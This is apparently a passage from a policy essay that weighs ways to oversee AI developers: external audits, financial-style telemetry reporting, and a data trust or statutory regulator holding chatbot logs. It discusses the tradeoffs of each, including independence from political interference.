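Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors access to a developer's non-public information, including by letting them inspect the inside of its models, read its records of decisions and interview its staff. The auditors would choose their own methods and publish their conclusions, with sensitive details removed. They could also examine how the company uses its models internally, which users' chats would not show.

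The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access and a broader view of the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because models and users change quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic monitoring between audits. They also want a body to supervise auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

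Another alternative is to copy financial reporting. Listed companies publish regular results under common accounting rules, and regulators can demand the underlying records. AI developers could publish monthly counts of refusals and blocked attacks, send a regulator daily counts by product and country, and let auditors inspect the traces behind any count. Nobody appears to run such a system for AI. Strauss and colleagues argue that such access is becoming more feasible because standard tools for monitoring AI systems, such as OpenTelemetry, already exist.

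Deciding what to count would be the hard part. Accountants have detailed rules for revenue, but there is no agreed definition of a harmful medical answer. A developer could lower its refusal rate by training its model to answer vaguely. A fixed set of measures would also miss the false advice about syphilis unless someone had thought to look for it in advance.

### What a trust would add

| Route | What it shows | Who chooses the questions | Who can check the answers | What a trust would add |
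|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Common uses, especially at work | The company | Outsiders can check only the published tables | Questions about failures, and the same definitions for every company |
| Donated conversations | What volunteers asked and were told | Any researcher for WildChat; the project team for Rutgers | Anyone for WildChat; the project team for Rutgers | Other people's conversations and the developer's internal records |
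| Article 40 | Data on systemic risks in the EU | Vetted researchers | Other vetted researchers | An archive that outlasts each project |
| Public tool like Google Trends (proposed) | How often prompts mention a term | Anyone | Only people with access to the logs | A check on the counts |
| Audits | Whether a company's safety claims are true | The auditors | A supervisor of auditors, if one exists | Records from between audits |
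| Telemetry feed (an idea) | A fixed set of measures | Whoever sets the standard | Auditors and regulators | Answers to questions outside the standard |

A trust would duplicate some of this work. Article 40 already sets out a process for vetting researchers, and auditors would need much the same secure access as trustees. A trust that only vetted researchers and arranged secure access would not be worth its cost.

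A trust would be more useful for continuity. A company can stop publishing, or change its categories so that outsiders can't tell whether use has changed or only the method. Trustees could run the old and new methods on the same logs. They would also keep the logs after a researcher's project ended or an audit went out of date.

A second advantage is the trustees' duty of loyalty. Auditors usually depend on their clients for fees, and researchers can drop a question that no longer interests them. Trustees with a research purpose would have to pursue it even when the results were dull or embarrassing to a developer.

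The strongest argument for a trust is that it could pool the logs of rival companies. No developer will give its conversations to a competitor, but several might have to give them to the same trustees. The trustees could then apply one definition of work to conversations with both Claude and Gemini, or check whether several chatbots give the same wrong advice about syphilis. Vetted researchers could request data from several companies under Article 40, but they would have to reconcile whatever each company supplied.

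### The case for a regulator

A regulator could provide all three advantages with fewer steps. Unwilling developers will deposit full logs only if a law makes them, and that law could require them to send the logs straight to the regulator. The regulator could inspect a developer's computers, fine the developer for missing records, and make the same demands of any company that bought it, whereas trustees would have to sue or ask a regulator for help. Taxes could pay for the regulator, and voters, who do not elect trustees, could remove the politicians responsible for it.

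The best version of a statutory archive would work like a national statistics office. These offices collect confidential records from companies, let approved researchers study them under secure conditions, and publish totals. US law forbids the Census Bureau to give anyone's answers to the police or the tax authorities, and employees who break this rule can go to prison. An AI archive could have similar rules without relying on trust law.

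The main reply is that trustees are further from political control than government agencies are. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak jobs figures. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, and the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. AI logs would be more tempting to governments, because they record what people ask in private about their health, religion and government.

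A president could not dismiss the trustees for publishing an awkward finding if only a court had the power to remove them. But a legislature that ordered developers to deposit their logs could later order the trustees to hand over those logs. A rich developer may also find trustees easier to influence than officials. A trust is probably better than a statutory archive unless the country's statistics office is well protected from politicians.

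The law could also divide the work between a regulator and trustees. The regulator would make developers deposit their logs and punish them for leaving anything out, while the trustees would hold the logs and decide who could study them. The regulator would receive the trustees' findings and reports of serious incidents, but it would need a court order to read anyone's conversations, as would a minister who wanted to know who had asked a chatbot about a protest.
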